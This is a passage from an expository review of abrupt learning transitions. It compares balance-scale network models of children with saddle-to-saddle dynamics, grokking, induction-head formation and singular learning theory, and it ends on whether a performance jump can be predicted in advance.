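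Schapiro and McClelland do not conclude that their network changes discontinuously. Most of its sudden jumps began when the difference in distance went from one to two, which suggests that the network was already close to using distance and needed only a small increase to start. Its hysteresis was also usually small. They argue that most children show similar signs of gradual change, so the catastrophe flags do not prove a discontinuity in children either.

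### Where the children changed more than the network

The match is weaker for large changes. Eleven children started to answer correctly only at a difference of four or five and did so from then on. They account for 11 of the 26 sudden jumps, though Schapiro and McClelland call such cases rare because they make up only 3.5% of all the children. Five children jumped at four, but the network never did. It could not have jumped at five, which was beyond its range.

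Scores before and after the hysteresis test also show fewer and smaller improvements in the network than in children. Of the children who began with the Rule I score, 35% improved, compared with 12% of the network's sessions. Among those that improved, 23 of 54 children went straight to the Rule II score or higher, but only 7 of 65 sessions did. Adding noise did not make the network jump from one rule to the other more often. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may have changed abruptly, perhaps by using an explicit rule, and suggest that a different network design might produce larger changes.

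Another difference is how long the change lasts. The program reset both gains to 1 before every session and the weights did not change during testing, so no change in the network carried over from one session to the next. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser tested 420 children, some of whom saw a series of distance problems in which the difference grew. Nearly half of the Rule I users in this group moved to Rule II, whether or not they saw the correct answers. Among Rule I users who saw neither the series nor the correct answers, only about 6% did.

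Two weeks later, about 55% of all the children followed Rule II, up from about 30% at the start. This analysis combined children who had received feedback with those who had not, so it does not show how much improvement lasts without feedback. If a substantial part lasts, temporary changes in gain cannot be the whole explanation.

### What the hysteresis test measures

The experiment tests a child or a network on a few problems in one session, as the picture on the page changes smoothly. It does not follow a child from Rule I to Rule II over months of experience, or a network over many epochs of training. A network could pass the test after learning at a steady rate, or fail it after a long plateau and a sharp drop in loss.

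Testing for hysteresis in training would require changing the training data in both directions. An experimenter could slowly raise the share of problems in which distance matters until the network starts to use distance, then lower that share and see whether the network stops using distance at a different level. Neither Schapiro and McClelland nor the Amsterdam group, in its experiments with children, ran an equivalent test.

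A threshold with feedback produced hysteresis in the extended network. The response rule turned a graded output into a definite answer, and that answer changed how steeply the units responded. Gradual weight changes had brought some networks close to the boundary between two answers, but the weights stayed fixed while the network switched. The result therefore shows that a network can pass this test without new units, but not that the compounding of weights would be enough.

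It is also unclear whether the extended network has a true discontinuity. Each answer reinforces itself, so a problem near the boundary may have two stable responses, as the cusp model requires. Schapiro and McClelland stress that the underlying changes are small and continuous, but catastrophe theory also assumes this. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the signs reveal explicit rules, and the signs cannot settle this.

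Other mechanisms can produce the same signs. Schapiro and McClelland let the network's weights change in response to its own answers during the test. This produced many cases of hysteresis and sudden jumps, but the network did worse on the final test because it had become biased towards one side of the beam. Children did better on that test, so a mechanism that is wrong for children can still pass the tests for a discontinuity.

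A model with explicit rules can pass as well. In *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003), van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas describe one that either uses distance in its decision or ignores it. Schapiro and McClelland explain that the model starts using distance once distance becomes noticeable enough, and that each use makes distance easier to use again. If this boost is small, the model shows the Maxwell pattern. A medium boost produces hysteresis, and a large one produces a sudden jump. Schapiro and McClelland note that nobody had compared how often the model produces each pattern with how often children do.

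Growing networks have not matched children better on related tests. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas, Jansen and colleagues (2007) applied latent class analysis to cascade-correlation networks. The networks acquired some of the rules that people use, but also rules that nobody had seen in people, and apparently failed to master torque.

### Adaptive resonance networks

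A network whose units influence one another in loops can have several stable states without an adjustable gain. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, proposed such a network as an alternative to both McClelland's design and recruiting new units. They wanted a bifurcation, a point at which a smooth change in some quantity alters the number or kind of stable states.

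An adaptive resonance network sorts patterns into categories. A layer of feature units activates a layer of category units, which excite and inhibit one another. The category units that remain active send an expected pattern back to the feature units. If this pattern matches the input well enough, the weights adjust to store the input pattern. Otherwise, the network suppresses those category units and activates others.

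Raijmakers and Molenaar varied how far the inhibition between category units reaches. In a layer of 25 category units, 12 were active at once when the reach was very short. The number mostly fell as the reach increased, until only one unit was active, and at the longest reach none were. The stable patterns of activity change at bifurcations even though the reach changes smoothly.

The number of active units affects what the network can represent. When only one unit is active, each category has its own unit, so the code cannot show that two categories are similar. In a simulation with a shorter reach, six or seven units were active for each of four input patterns. The two most similar patterns shared five of their seven active units, so the code reflected their similarity. The total number of units stayed the same, which Raijmakers and Molenaar see as a possible answer to Fodor, who held that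 a learner can become more powerful only if something adds to its resources.

They acknowledge that they had not shown that the shared code is more powerful, and that they set the reach by hand and kept it fixed while the network learned. To complete the argument, they would need a network whose connections mature during learning and that crosses a bifurcation as a result. They knew of no model of a developmental transition that did this, and thought building one for a realistic task would be extremely difficult because bifurcations make a network unstable.

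## Is a dormant unit becoming active the same as adding a new one?

Raijmakers and Molenaar changed the number of active units in their network by hand. When a network starts from very small weights, gradient descent can raise this number by itself. At first the network behaves as if it had no hidden units, later as if it had one or a few, and the loss drops each time more units come into use. The architecture never changes and the weights move in small steps, as in McClelland's account, but each drop looks much like the recruitment of a new unit.

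### How dormant units become active

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe this process for networks with one hidden layer. Hidden unit i has incoming weights w and outgoing weights a, and the network adds up the units' contributions:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

The activation function σ must give zero when the net input is zero. A unit is dormant while all its weights are close to zero, and active once they are large enough to affect the output.

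If the dormant units' weights are exactly zero and the active units have reached the best solution available without them, the gradient is zero for the whole network. A dormant unit's incoming weights get no correction while its outgoing weights are zero, and its outgoing weights get none while its incoming weights are zero. Each way of dividing the units into dormant and active can therefore have its own stationary points, and a network with ten hidden units has 1,024 such divisions. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to a few of these points in turn.

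In a network of this kind, the units influence one another's training only through the remaining error, r(x), which is the correct output minus the network's output. Dormant units hardly change the output, so this error depends almost entirely on the active units, and each dormant unit trains as if the other dormant units were absent. Kunin and colleagues define a dormant unit's utility as

$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)\cdot r(x)\,\big]$$

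A unit's utility is its contribution multiplied by the remaining error, averaged over the inputs. If there are several outputs, the products are summed over them. Utility is high when the contribution tends to push the output in the direction that reduces the error.

Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The weights of each dormant unit turn towards a direction with higher utility, while the active units stay in equilibrium. The loss barely changes.
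2. The dormant units also grow, and units with higher utility grow faster. The first one whose weights reach a combined length of 1 becomes active.
3. All the active units, including the new one, adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utility of every unit that is still dormant.

The cycle ends when no dormant units are left or when the network reaches a minimum of the loss.

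The time of each jump is easiest to calculate when a unit's contribution is a product of two small weights, as in a linear network. If θ stands for all of a unit's weights, and we measure time in units of 1/η training steps as before, the length of θ grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\|\theta_i\|}{dt} = 2\,U_i\,\|\theta_i\|$$

Here U is the utility the unit would have if its weights were rescaled to length 1. The unit becomes active at the time τ when

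$$\int_0^{\tau} 2\,U_i\,dt = \ln\frac{1}{\|\theta_i(0)\|}$$

The linear network with two weights can be used to check the formula. If both weights start at 0.001 and the target strength is 1, their combined length is 0.00141 and the utility is 0.5. The formula then puts the jump at t = 6.56. In the exact solution, the weights reach length 1 at t = 6.91. The estimate is a little early because it ignores that the error shrinks as the unit grows. Smaller starting weights make the wait longer but leave this difference at about 0.35, so the relative error shrinks.

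When a unit's contribution is a product of three or more small weights, starting with smaller weights lengthens the time before the unit becomes active according to a power law rather than logarithmically. The same is true of longer chains of weights.

Kunin and colleagues proved that the cycle matches gradient descent in one case, the diagonal linear network, in which each input reaches the output through its own pair of weights. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the order and timing of the activations converge to those that Pesme and Flammarion derived for gradient descent with very small steps. In these networks, an active unit can become dormant again, and must do so before its contribution can change sign.

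### Modular addition

The most detailed application of the theory is to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 20, for example, 15 + 8 = 3. Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a list of 20 values, made by shifting a fixed template. Given the lists for two numbers, the network had to produce the list for their sum. The template combined three cosine waves, with one, three and five cycles across the list and amplitudes of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The network had 18 hidden units, each of which squared its net input.

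Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant unit has the highest utility when its weights themselves form a wave, at the frequency of the template's strongest wave. Once the network has learned this wave, it disappears from the remaining error, and the remaining dormant units align with the next strongest. Their formula for the loss on each plateau gives these values:

| Waves learned | Loss | Share of the starting loss removed by the latest drop |
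|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.56 | |
| 1 | 1.56 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 19% |
| 3 | 0 | 5% |

In the simulation, the network learned the waves in this order, and the theory closely predicted the course of training. The highest possible utility is proportional to the cube of the wave's amplitude, so halving the amplitude cuts it to an eighth. A dormant unit of a given size would therefore take eight times as long to become active for the second wave as for the first. The actual wait is shorter because the dormant units have already grown a little during the first plateau.

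A single drop in the loss can involve more than one unit. For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues assumed that a group of units becomes active together, and showed that six units are enough to learn one wave as well as possible. At the end of their simulation, the 18 units fell into groups with different frequencies.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to longer sequences of operations, including operations whose order matters, such as rotations and reflections of a triangle. Networks with one hidden layer again learn one component at a time if they start from vanishingly small weights. But the number of hidden units they need to learn the task perfectly grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A network of fixed size can only activate units it already has, so it must have enough of them from the start.

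### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, found the same pattern in several kinds of network. In their theory, a unit can be an ordinary hidden unit, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that an image network applies at every position) or an attention head (one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel in a transformer).

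A wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. If we train a network with one hidden unit until it stops improving, then add a second unit whose weights are all zero, the output doesn't change. The gradient also stays zero for common activation functions that give zero at zero. We could instead copy the first unit and split its outgoing weights between the two. Either way, the best solution of the narrow network is a stationary point of the wide one. It is usually a saddle point, because using the extra unit can lower the loss.

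The wide network can also stay in such a state while it trains. Two units with identical weights receive identical corrections, so they remain identical and act as a single unit. A network that starts near such a state follows a similar path at first. It approaches the best solution for a small number of effective units, stays near it for some time, and then leaves in a direction that brings another effective unit into use. For example, the output of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight segments that gains bends during training. Zhang and colleagues say that the network "recruits" effective units, which is also Shultz's term.

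Their theory gives two reasons why effective units come into use one after another. In linear networks, the cause is the data. The weights of all the hidden units grow fastest along the strongest pattern, so no unit stays dormant while the others grow, and the units become scaled copies of one another. The next drop comes when the weights of all the units grow along a second pattern. An effective unit in these networks is therefore a direction shared by all the hidden units, not a particular hidden unit.

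How well the patterns separate depends on how much they differ in strength. If the weights start at about ε, and the two strongest patterns have strengths s₁ and s₂, then by the time the first pattern's weights reach ordinary size, those of the second have a size of about

$$\varepsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}$$

With ε at one millionth, this is 0.001 if the second pattern is half as strong as the first. If the second pattern is 90% as strong, this is 0.25, and there is hardly a separate stage.

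In other networks, the cause is chance differences between the units' starting weights. This happens when a unit's response depends on the square of its incoming weights, or on a product of two of them. The simplest equation of this kind is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2$$

When growth is proportional to v², a unit that starts at 0.0010 reaches 1 when one that starts at 0.0009 has only reached 0.009. If growth were proportional to v, the second unit would have reached 0.9. With the square, a small head start leaves one unit large and the others near zero, which is much closer to recruiting a single unit.

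Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction with linear networks and with linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the step that turns scores into shares:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units or attention heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Patterns closer in strength | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Patterns equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Later plateaus remain, but are shorter |

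Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus because the more random starting values there are, the closer together the largest ones tend to be. These results support the theory better than a single staircase-shaped curve would, because the same change affects the two kinds of network differently, as the theory predicts.

Larger random starting weights also shortened the plateaus. But plateaus can occur even when the starting weights are large. Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large starting weights that followed only a few directions, apart from a small disturbance. The loss fell immediately, then showed plateaus and further drops. The theory requires a start near a state with too few effective units, and very small weights are one way to meet that requirement.

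### Utility and the cascade-correlation score

Cascade-correlation also chooses units by how well they agree with the remaining error. Its score for a candidate adds up the absolute covariances between the candidate's activation and the error at each output. To compare the two measures, let V be a hidden unit's activation and let

$$c_o = \mathbb{E}\,[\,V\,r_o\,]$$

be the average product of this activation and the error at output o. If the unit's outgoing weights have a fixed length, its utility is highest when they are proportional to these averages. That highest utility is proportional to

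$$\sqrt{\sum_o c_o^2}$$

The cascade-correlation score subtracts the averages of V and the error before multiplying them. This makes no difference if the output units are linear and training has already brought the average error to zero. The score is then proportional to

$$\sum_o |c_o|$$

The two measures rank units in the same order when there is one output, but can rank them differently when there are several. Suppose one unit has averages of 3 and 4 at two outputs and another has 0 and 6. The first unit scores higher under cascade-correlation, by 7 to 6, while the second has the higher utility, by 6 to 5.

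Cascade-correlation uses the absolute value because a candidate has no outgoing weights yet, and they can take either sign after installation. A dormant unit already has outgoing weights. If they have the wrong sign, its utility can be negative at first, and the unit has to change direction before it can grow.

The two processes can also select different units because a dormant unit's starting length, as well as its utility, affects how soon it becomes active. Suppose one unit has a utility of 0.5 and starts at length 0.001, while another has a utility of 0.4 and starts at 0.01. If their utilities stay constant, the first takes 6.9 units of time to become active and the second takes 5.8, so the less useful unit becomes active first. Cascade-correlation instead trains the candidates until they stop improving and then installs the one with the highest score.

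After adding a unit, cascade-correlation permanently freezes its incoming weights, so later training can change how the network uses the unit but not what it responds to. In Kunin and colleagues' cycle, every active unit keeps adapting. Cascade-correlation also discards the losing candidates and draws a new pool for the next round, whereas dormant units in a fixed network keep the size and direction their weights have reached, so part of the preparation for later jumps happens during earlier plateaus. But a fixed network may run out of dormant units, while a growing network can keep adding new units.

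The two cases also differ in depth. In standard cascade-correlation, a new unit can build on what earlier hidden units respond to, whereas the units in Kunin and colleagues' theory are all in one layer.

### Shultz and Mareschal's reply

Psychologists considered the comparison long before this theory existed. A hidden unit with small random weights has little influence at first, and training can make it important. Shultz and Mareschal (1997), in *Rethinking innateness, learning, and constructivism*, argued that this differs from recruiting a new unit, and *Developmental Transitions* repeats their argument. Even a seemingly useless unit in a fixed network sends some activation to other units, and its weights affect the error signals that training uses to adjust the rest of the network. A candidate unit not yet installed in a growing network does neither. On this view, a fixed network searches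 a large space of weights from the beginning, whereas a growing network starts with a smaller one, which may help it with difficult problems.

The strength of this reply depends on how large the starting weights are. A linear hidden unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 0.5 adds a quarter of its input to the output. If both weights are 0.001, it adds one millionth. In a network with one hidden layer, the unit affects the training of the other units only through the remaining error, so its influence on them shrinks by the same factor. A thousand units with these smaller weights and random signs would typically add only about 0.00003 of the input in total.

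The reply is a good one for the networks psychologists were using. McClelland's starting weights ranged up to 0.5, and his logistic units had an activation of 0.5 even when their net input was zero, so they sent a signal through their outgoing weights however small their incoming weights were. If a unit's activation is instead zero when its net input is zero, the reply gets weaker as the starting weights shrink, because the network's output approaches that of a network without the dormant units.

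A dormant unit's influence cannot disappear completely, though, because the unit receives corrections only through its connection, however weak, to the output. So the activity that Shultz and Mareschal treat as a difference from recruitment also allows a dormant unit to become active. A cascade-correlation candidate does not need this activity, because a separate procedure trains its incoming weights.

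The answer also depends on whether we count training as a search through weights or through the functions the network computes. During a plateau, gradient descent adjusts every weight in a fixed network, including those of the dormant units, so Shultz and Mareschal are right that it searches the larger space of weights. But when the weights start very small, the functions the network computes stay close to those of a narrower network. Cascade-correlation also adjusts many weights that do not affect the output, but they belong to a pool of candidate units kept outside the network.

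A fixed network with enough dormant units already has the capacity to represent a solution, however small its starting weights are, so it remains the kind of learner Fodor described. This matters much less for explaining a jump, because performance in both fixed and growing networks stays flat until another unit starts to contribute. A dormant unit that becomes active can therefore have the same effect on a learning curve as a new unit, without adding capacity.

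### Where the theory stops working

Not every network that starts from small weights learns in this way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of networks that use tanh, an S-shaped activation function that gives zero at zero. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the hidden units first align with one another, as they do in a linear network. But once their weights have grown, aligned tanh units are no longer equivalent to a single unit, because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z). Nothing then guides the network towards the best solution for one unit, and Zhang and colleagues think that tanh networks probably do not show saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. This seriously limits how well the theory applies to the older models of children, many of which used S-shaped units.

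The theory is also incomplete for deeper networks. Kunin and colleagues' theory covers only one hidden layer, and nobody has proved in general that their cycle matches gradient descent, though there is a proof for diagonal linear networks. Zhang and colleagues' results about narrow solutions inside wide networks hold at any depth, but their analysis of how training moves between these solutions does not. In simulations, many deeper networks also moved from one saddle point to another.

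It is also unclear which layers of a deep network gain effective units at each jump. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers might also bring whole layers into use, because their skip connections let signals bypass a layer. They cite evidence that large transformers keep their performance after researchers remove up to half of the deeper layers and briefly train the rest. This fits the suggestion and shows that the finished models can do without those layers, but it doesn't show that training brought layers into use one at a time.

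Larger networks may learn so many things at once that separate drops disappear. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyses what happens when the number of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow together. In a network of finite size, shrinking the starting weights produces separate drops, one for each pattern. If the network becomes infinitely large first, the drops merge into a smooth decline, even when the starting weights then shrink towards zero.

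A rough calculation shows that the steps overlap when a network has many patterns to learn. Suppose a linear network has to learn 500 patterns with strengths between 1 and 2, and each pattern starts at the same tiny strength u₀. The formula for the two-weight network implies that the strongest pattern reaches half its full strength after about ¼ ln(1/u₀) units of time, and the weakest after about ½ ln(1/u₀). Each pattern takes between 1.1 and 2.2 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%. For the 500 rises not to overlap, u₀ would have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁵⁰, far smaller than any positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can store.

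Such a network can still learn individual patterns abruptly. In Martin and colleagues' theory, the network at any given time uses almost all of each pattern above a certain strength and almost none of the weaker ones, and this cutoff falls steadily as training continues. This agrees with a suggestion by Kunin and colleagues. They concede that real loss curves often show no visible steps, but they cite work that explains smooth curves as the sum of many small transitions. By the same reasoning, a few patterns much stronger than the others should still produce visible drops in the loss.

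## What changes inside a network before its performance jumps

In the theory of Kunin and colleagues, dormant units keep growing throughout a plateau. Networks outside the theory may also make progress while their performance is flat, or they may just drift until they find a solution. Small networks are best for testing this, because researchers can often work out what the finished network computes and then check how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints.

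### Attention on the plateau

Gopalani and Hu tracked a transformer with one layer and one attention head as it learned to add neighbouring numbers. The input is a list of 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The first output must copy the first number, and each later output must be the sum of two neighbours modulo 17. The network gets 256 new lists at every training step, so it cannot succeed by memorising.

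Gopalani and Hu left out the step that turns attention scores into percentages that add up to 100%. Other researchers had argued that this step contributes to abrupt learning because it can make the gradients extremely small. Without it, the loss still stayed flat and then dropped sharply.

In roughly the first 50 training steps, the network began to repeat itself. About 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. The activations for different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction). The first position, which the network soon got right, was an exception. Neither pattern existed before training. The near-parallel activations also appear very early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo-2.

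Meanwhile, the network's attention slowly improved. Each output depends on only one or two inputs, and Gopalani and Hu measured the fraction of attention that went to those inputs. This fraction rose from almost 0 to almost 0.8 over the run, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely changed, but the fraction rose noticeably and the repetition began to fade.

Attention might have improved early without having anything to do with the later drop, so Gopalani and Hu interfered with it:

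| Intervention | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the relevant inputs by 10 from the start | Shorter, with a brief peak in similarity of only about 0.6 |
| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 | Much longer, with more repetition |
| Install the finished attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens), and train the rest | No significant plateau |
| Install the finished embeddings or the finished hidden layer, and train the rest | Plateau remains |

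The last two rows are the most informative. When the network started with attention already trained, it learned everything else quickly, but starting with the other parts already trained hardly helped. The loss therefore stayed flat because the network was slow to learn attention.

Multiplying the attention by 10 is a less clean test because it makes the relevant inputs more influential but also makes the corrections to the attention they receive ten times as large. The plateau may have been shorter simply because attention learned faster, which would fit the compounding explanation.

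Gopalani and Hu do not know why attention is slow to learn in these tasks. One clue is that the loss showed no noticeable plateau when every output had to repeat the first input. Repetition seems easy for a transformer to learn, which may be why it comes first.

### Random search or steady progress

The idea of hidden progress became prominent in 2022 through the parity task, in which a network has to find which k digits determine the answer. A learner that picks a wrong set of digits is right half the time, even if only one digit is wrong. It therefore seems that a network could only try sets at random, and the plateau would be the time it spends searching.

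Barak and colleagues found several signs that networks do not learn by random search before their performance jumps. A random search sometimes succeeds early, and it is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any other single try. In a million training runs, no network learned the task much sooner than usual. Runs with the same starting weights but different training data took similar amounts of time. Widening the network should speed up a random search by allowing more possibilities to be tried at once, but beyond a certain width the networks learned no faster.

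Barak and colleagues also showed that the gradient can contain slight information about which digits matter from the first step. Suppose two digits out of 51 matter, and a ReLU unit starts with all its incoming weights at 1. The unit is active only if the digits add up to more than zero, and then each digit is slightly more likely to be +1 than −1. The first correction to a digit's weight depends on the average product of that digit and the correct answer while the unit is active.

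The product of the parity and a relevant digit equals the other relevant digit, because any digit multiplied by itself is 1. Its average is therefore slightly positive. For an irrelevant digit, the result is a product of three different digits, whose average is almost zero. The corrections are about 0.056 for the relevant digits and 0.001 for the others, a ratio of 49. Although this unit cannot compute parity alone, its gradient already distinguishes the relevant digits from the others.

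The clue gets weaker as more digits matter. For even k and n digits in total, the difference between the two corrections shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-(k-1)/2}$$

so training has to accumulate it over many more examples. Barak and colleagues tracked this accumulation by recording the largest change in any weight since the start. It grew while the error stayed flat, and it grew differently when they trained the network on random answers, from which there was nothing to learn.

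### Grokking

These networks received new examples at every step. A network trained repeatedly on the same limited set may fit that set early but do badly on new examples until much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, after the paper *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022).

Their most dramatic example was division modulo 97. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the possible problems, and it got nearly all of these right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, its accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The rise may therefore have taken longer than the wait before it, and it looks sudden mainly when we plot the steps on a logarithmic scale.

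The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, using about 25–30% of the possible problems. Each percentage point less data in this range raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so five points less would multiply that time by five to eight. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes they tried.

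Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, and they trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. The finished network treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. To find the sum of a and b, it scores every possible answer c with waves of the form

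$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each wave has its highest value, 1, at the correct answer. A wave with k = 1 has a value of 0.998 at the next number, which is hard to distinguish from 1. This network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, these waves add up to 5 at the correct answer and about −2 at its neighbour.

Nanda and colleagues used these waves to define two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the error when only the five waves remain in the network's output. Excluded loss is the error on the training problems after removing those waves. Together they divide the run into three phases:

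| Epochs | Error on unseen problems | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | The network memorises the training problems without using the waves |
| 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorised answers |

The network was therefore building its solution for about 8,000 epochs before its performance on new problems improved. Its output also contained a memorised part, which must have been making its answers to new problems worse, because the waves alone already gave better answers than the full output. Performance improved suddenly when the memorised part disappeared.

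The network had 512 hidden units throughout, so the jump did not require adding any. Grokking can also happen without hidden units. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) shows that it occurs in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, use the overall size of the weights to explain the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size is in an intermediate range. On this account, a network whose weights are too large can fit its training data at once, but generalises only after the weights have shrunk. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks.

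Grokking in its standard form may be rare outside such experiments. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe it in realistic settings had so far failed. But the sharp fall in loss does not depend on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough examples, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, yet both still fell sharply after some number of epochs. Memorisation therefore explains why generalisation came late, but not why learning was abrupt.

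### Induction heads

The best-studied jump in language models is in their ability to predict repeated text. If a story has mentioned "Ada Quill" and "Ada" comes up again, a model can predict "Quill" from the earlier mention. This takes two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head adds to each token a record of the one before it. An induction head in a later layer then uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier "Ada", and copies that token, "Quill", to the output.

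In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied how induction heads form, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises their results. The heads appeared in a narrow window between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

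Olsson's group then built the previous-token step into the architecture, so a single layer could carry out the whole mechanism. With this change, one-layer models gained the ability, which they otherwise never acquire, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is better evidence than the shared timing, because it shows that how soon the mechanism can form affects when a model learns to use earlier text.

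Part of the explanation for the jump is that neither head is useful without the other, just as neither weight in the linear two-weight network is useful while the other is zero. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that the full explanation is more complicated. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same kind as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to look up the answer in the sequence itself.

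There were five possible labels, so a blind guess would be right 20% of the time. The network soon reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there for a while, and then jumped to 99.99%.

All eight heads in the second layer came to work as induction heads to some degree. The strongest emerged first. With only that head active, the finished network got about 98% of the answers right, and it did about as well with only the other seven. Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the eight heads active. All of them learned the task, though later than the full network.

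The number of heads cannot explain why the loss drops suddenly, because the networks with a single active head also went through a plateau and then a sudden drop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites this work as a case where gradual contributions from many heads add up to a sharp change, but a sum of gradual curves is usually gradual too.

Another finding by Singh and colleagues explains the jump better. They held chosen activations at set values throughout training to study parts of the mechanism separately. They identified three parts that each develop smoothly, and suggest that the interaction between them produces the jump. One part copies the label to the output, a step that researchers had often assumed to be easy. If the mechanism's performance is proportional to the product of the three parts' strengths, it will barely work while all three are weak and then improve quickly, as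 in a chain of three weights.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics associated with Sumio Watanabe, gives a more general account of jumps. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so some solutions have far more equally good settings around them than others. The theory treats those solutions as simpler.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε, apart from logarithmic factors,

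$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

For a single weight w with loss w², reducing ε by a factor of 100 narrows the range of acceptable weights by a factor of 10, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range narrows by a factor of only about 3, so λ is 1/4. A lower λ means a flatter and simpler solution.

With n training examples, the theory compares regions of weight settings by the approximate score

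$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where L is the loss in the region, and the region with the lowest score dominates. Suppose a simple region has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 20. The simple region wins until there are about 14,000 examples, and then the complex one takes over. A smooth increase in data can thus cause a sudden change of solution.

However, this formula describes Bayesian learning, which takes all settings of the weights into account at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Researchers therefore test whether λ behaves as expected in real training runs. They estimate it at each checkpoint by moving the weights randomly near their current values and recording how much the loss rises.

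*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two such tests. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that estimates of λ for transformers changed at the same points in training as known developments inside the network. George Wang and colleagues made separate estimates for individual attention heads in a two-layer transformer and found that heads with the same function had similar curves. These results support using λ to detect changes, but they are weak evidence about what causes the changes. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics also predicts that training moves from simpler to more complex solutions, so the two accounts may be compatible.

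### Measures found after the jump

Most of this evidence is limited because it depends on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies in the finished network, then measured them in earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the same run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when a jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) comes to the same conclusion about nearly all early-warning signals, including changes in λ. Anyone who tries enough measures on a finished run will probably find one that changed before the jump.

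Some measures also give little or no warning on new tasks. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to decide whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). In the four runs they examined, a version of restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did, after a plateau of thousands of epochs. The distance the weights had moved from their starting values, which is similar to Barak and colleagues' measure, levelled off early and did not predict the later fall in test loss.

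The networks were still changing during the plateau. Lin and Wang saved the full state of training at many points on it, changed the weight decay by 1–5% for 500 epochs, and then returned it to its original value. In one run, early changes shifted the time of generalisation unpredictably. From about epoch 5,000, roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% accuracy on new examples, more weight decay consistently brought generalisation forward and less weight decay delayed it. Larger changes had larger effects.

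So a network can still be changing during a plateau that looks idle on standard measures. But the experiment cannot warn of a jump in advance, because Lin and Wang had to train each altered copy until it generalised to see what the change had done. They needed 3,310 copies for that one run. They also selected runs with a long plateau and a clear jump, which only 105 of 1,000 had.

Other proposed signals take less computation to measure. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that in modular arithmetic, the curvature of the loss in certain directions begins to rise sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalises. Blocking movement in those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not speed it up, so this rise in curvature is at most part of the cause.

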